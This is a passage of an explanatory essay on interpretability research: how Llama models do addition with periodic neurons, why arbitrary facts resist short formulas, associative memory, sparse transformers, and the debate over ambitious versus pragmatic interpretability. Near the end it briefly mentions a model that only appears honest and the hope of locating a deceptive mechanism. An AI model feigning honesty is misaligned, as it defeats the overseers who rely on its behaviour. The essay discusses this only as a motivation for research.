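Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that Llama 3 models use many of these same neurons for plain sums, word problems and Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but not another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected over 97% of failed additions and subtractions. But these neurons are in the layers where the answer first becomes readable, so the copying may largely transfer a finished answer, and it reveals little about how the model calculated it.

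### Can both accounts be right?

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) come closest to reconciling them in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They asked Llama 3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model calculates 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 to February, rather than adding modulo 12. Patching activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February", and patching in the other direction made it answer "14". The numbers combine in layer 18, but a circle of months doesn't appear at the final position until layers 22 to 25, so inferring the algorithm from the circle would have given the wrong result.

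Most of the addition in layer 18 depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer. Deleting them cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while deleting all the layer's other neurons cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within a group, each neuron pushes the activation in its own direction on a circle, and the combined push points to the sum's position on that circle.

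In Nikankin and colleagues' classification, a neuron that responds to every fifth sum is a heuristic. It is also one piece of a wave with period 5, so the two descriptions are compatible for such neurons. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) had similarly suggested that heuristic neurons belong to circuits for separate digits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also reports single neurons in a Llama model that track a sum's last digit, its tens digit, or whether it is even.

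The wave description has the advantage of making predictions. All six periods divide 100, so each wave has the same value at 14 and 114. Feucht and colleagues did find that patching in the sum 14 also raised the probability of 114. If each period contributes a cosine of amplitude 1 to an answer's score, the correct answer scores 2.94 higher than its neighbours. Removing the period-2 wave reduces this lead to 0.94 but doesn't change the lead over answers an even distance away. When Feucht and colleagues deleted the two neurons with period 2, probability did move to neighbouring answers.

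Their account is still incomplete. They did not analyse how the model converts 14 to February, and they had to make the waves ten times larger than normal to steer the model with them. They also studied only one model in depth.

| Account | What the test kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J | Fitted waves as inputs to 4,587 neurons | About 75% of the performance with real inputs |
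| Nikankin and colleagues, Llama 3-8B | The real circuit | 96% of the relative logit |
| Feucht and colleagues, Llama 3.1-8B | 28 real neurons in one layer | 86% accuracy, down from 95% |

Only the first test replaced learned activity with a formula, and it had the largest shortfall. The other two left the learned weights in place, so they provide less evidence about whether anyone can write the calculation down.

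In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used Fourier transforms to find strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. They also trained an LSTM, an older recurrent design, whose wave with period 10 was stronger than a transformer's. A linear classifier could not read a number's last digit from the LSTM's vectors better than chance, but it scored 85 on the transformer's, where chance is 0 and perfect is 100. A strong wave is necessary but not sufficient for such a classifier to work. This undermines claims based only on a spectrum, but has less force against studies that also intervened on the waves, as Feucht and colleagues did.

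Longer numbers are a harder test for both accounts. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that the last digits of both inputs were readable in a small Llama model trained on arithmetic, but the last digit of their sum was almost absent. Improving the representation didn't stop accuracy from collapsing on numbers with more digits, perhaps partly because the model had trouble representing long numbers at all. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) argues that carrying is essential to addition, and questions whether the circuits found so far are unique and faithful. The objection is strongest for numbers that span several tokens. When a number like 47 is a single token, a wave with period 100 can represent the whole sum without a separate carrying step.

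### Most answer tables have no short formula

A better analysis might still produce a compact formula for addition in language models, but there is a mathematical obstacle to finding one for much of the knowledge stored in these models.

A table that gives one of p answers to each of p² input pairs can take p^(p²) forms. Specifying one of them takes p² · log₂ p bits, or about 87,000 for p = 113. There are fewer than 2ᵇ descriptions shorter than b bits, so fewer than one table in a thousand has a description more than 10 bits shorter than the table itself. Modular addition is a rare exception. For a typical table, any exact weight solution must contain as much information as the answers, because the weights determine the answers.

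The argument applies to typical tables, so it doesn't rule out a short formula for a particular one. For example, modular multiplication looks irregular until one sorts the numbers by their exponents. Facts about the world also have regularities (a person's name is a clue to their birthplace), and a model that tolerates errors can store less. But part of what a language model has to remember is arbitrary. If a million people were each born in one of 1,024 towns with no pattern, recording their birthplaces would take 10 million bits with any storage method.

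### Facts stored in a matrix

The method of storage can still have a short description. The theory of associative memory provides one. Give each subject a random key vector k of length 1 and each answer a random value vector v of length 1, and set the weights to

W = Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ

Multiplying this matrix by the key for fact j gives

W k_j = v_j + Σ_(i≠j) (k_i · k_j) v_i

The first term is the right answer. The rest is interference from other facts, which is small because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. An answer's score is the dot product of its value vector with the whole sum.

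Suppose the vectors have 1,000 dimensions, so W has a million weights, and W stores 10,000 facts with 10,000 possible answers. The right answer scores about 1. Wrong answers typically score within 0.1 of zero, and the highest scores about 0.4. With 100,000 facts, the highest wrong score would be about 1.2, so mistakes would be common. Perpendicular keys would remove the interference, but 1,000 dimensions have room for only 1,000 of them. As in Gromov's network with random phases, accepting some noise allows a simple formula to work, and here it also lets the matrix store far more than 1,000 facts.

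The formula for W is one line long, but using it requires the list of facts, which takes about 133,000 bits. As in the solution for word vectors, the short exact description covers the mechanism but not the content.

In 2024, Eshaan Nichani, Jason Lee and Alberto Bietti applied this idea to transformers in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*. By constructing the weights, they proved that a transformer with one attention layer and one layer of hidden neurons can recall every fact in an artificial task if either layer has roughly as many weights as there are facts, ignoring logarithmic factors. Real language models give related words similar vectors, as the months show, so the interference between these vectors should be less random than the formula assumes.

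### Training models that are easier to describe

Researchers can train a network that has fewer parts to explain than an ordinary one. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published in 2025. They forced most of the weights to be zero throughout training, so that each neuron had few connections. They then removed everything a chosen task didn't need.

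One task was to close a quotation in Python code with the matching kind of quotation mark. In the circuit that remained, two neurons detect a quotation mark and its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the text. Across the tasks, circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models with similar performance on the training objective.

Such circuits could be small enough to list every weight, which makes a full account more practical. But the weights still come from training, and no formula predicts them. The counting argument still applies to sparse models. If one weight in a thousand is non-zero, recording each one's position takes about 11 bits, in addition to its value. Sparse models are also less capable than dense models with the same number of weights. Making the models larger narrows this gap, but Gao and colleagues had not managed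 to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Researchers disagree about whether complete explanations are still worth pursuing. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, who had led the study of grokking in modular addition, and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had shifted away from near-complete reverse engineering. They now prefer to start from a concrete safety problem, measure progress on a proxy task, and try the simplest method first, even if that is just asking the model questions.

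Gao argued the other side the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Different internal mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, for example in an honest model and one that only appears honest, and researchers who understood the mechanisms could tell the two apart. Gao also counts the smaller, better-tested circuits of recent years as measurable progress towards full understanding.

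The results so far favour the pragmatists in the short term. ARC could not explain a network with 432 weights in *AlgZoo*, and the crosscoder bounds on TinyStories gave no useful guarantee for a whole model. Gao's argument about hidden differences is harder to dismiss, because Llama's circular representation of months suggested a plausible but wrong algorithm, and Feucht and colleagues had to trace the calculation to find the right one. But they did this without explaining the whole model, so the example also supports partial methods aimed at a specific question.

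The counting argument limits what the ambitious programme can achieve. A complete account of a large language model can't be short if it has to include every arbitrary fact. It could combine short descriptions of the mechanisms with a list of contents that is too long for anyone to read through but that a computer could search. Whether that would count as understanding depends on what people need it for. It might be enough to locate a deceptive mechanism, for example.

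Simon and colleagues, who made the case for a scientific theory of deep learning in April 2026, have a different goal. Their "learning mechanics" would predict broad statistics of training, internal representations and performance. They point to five kinds of evidence that it is emerging:

- solvable cases
- simplifying limits, such as networks of infinite width
- empirical laws, such as those relating performance to scale
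- a growing understanding of training settings such as the learning rate
- behaviour that recurs across very different networks.

They argue that the main obstacle is complexity, since researchers can record every weight and every step of training. They prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to worst-case guarantees, and they don't want a theory that describes everything, which they compare to a map as large as the world.

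A theory of averages avoids the counting argument because it doesn't have to reproduce individual facts. But it also gives up the main attraction of an exact weight solution, the ability to derive the network's answer to any particular input. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet found a simple description of natural data. Word vectors are an encouraging case because the simplified model uses only pair counts. But a language model also learns from the order and context of words, and no known table plays the role of M for it.

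In their paper on symmetry, Karkada and colleagues suggest dividing the work between a theory of how training produces representations and a study of how a finished model combines them. Explaining how models represent and add months required both, because word statistics predicted the circle of months, but only interventions on Llama showed that the model does its addition outside that circle.
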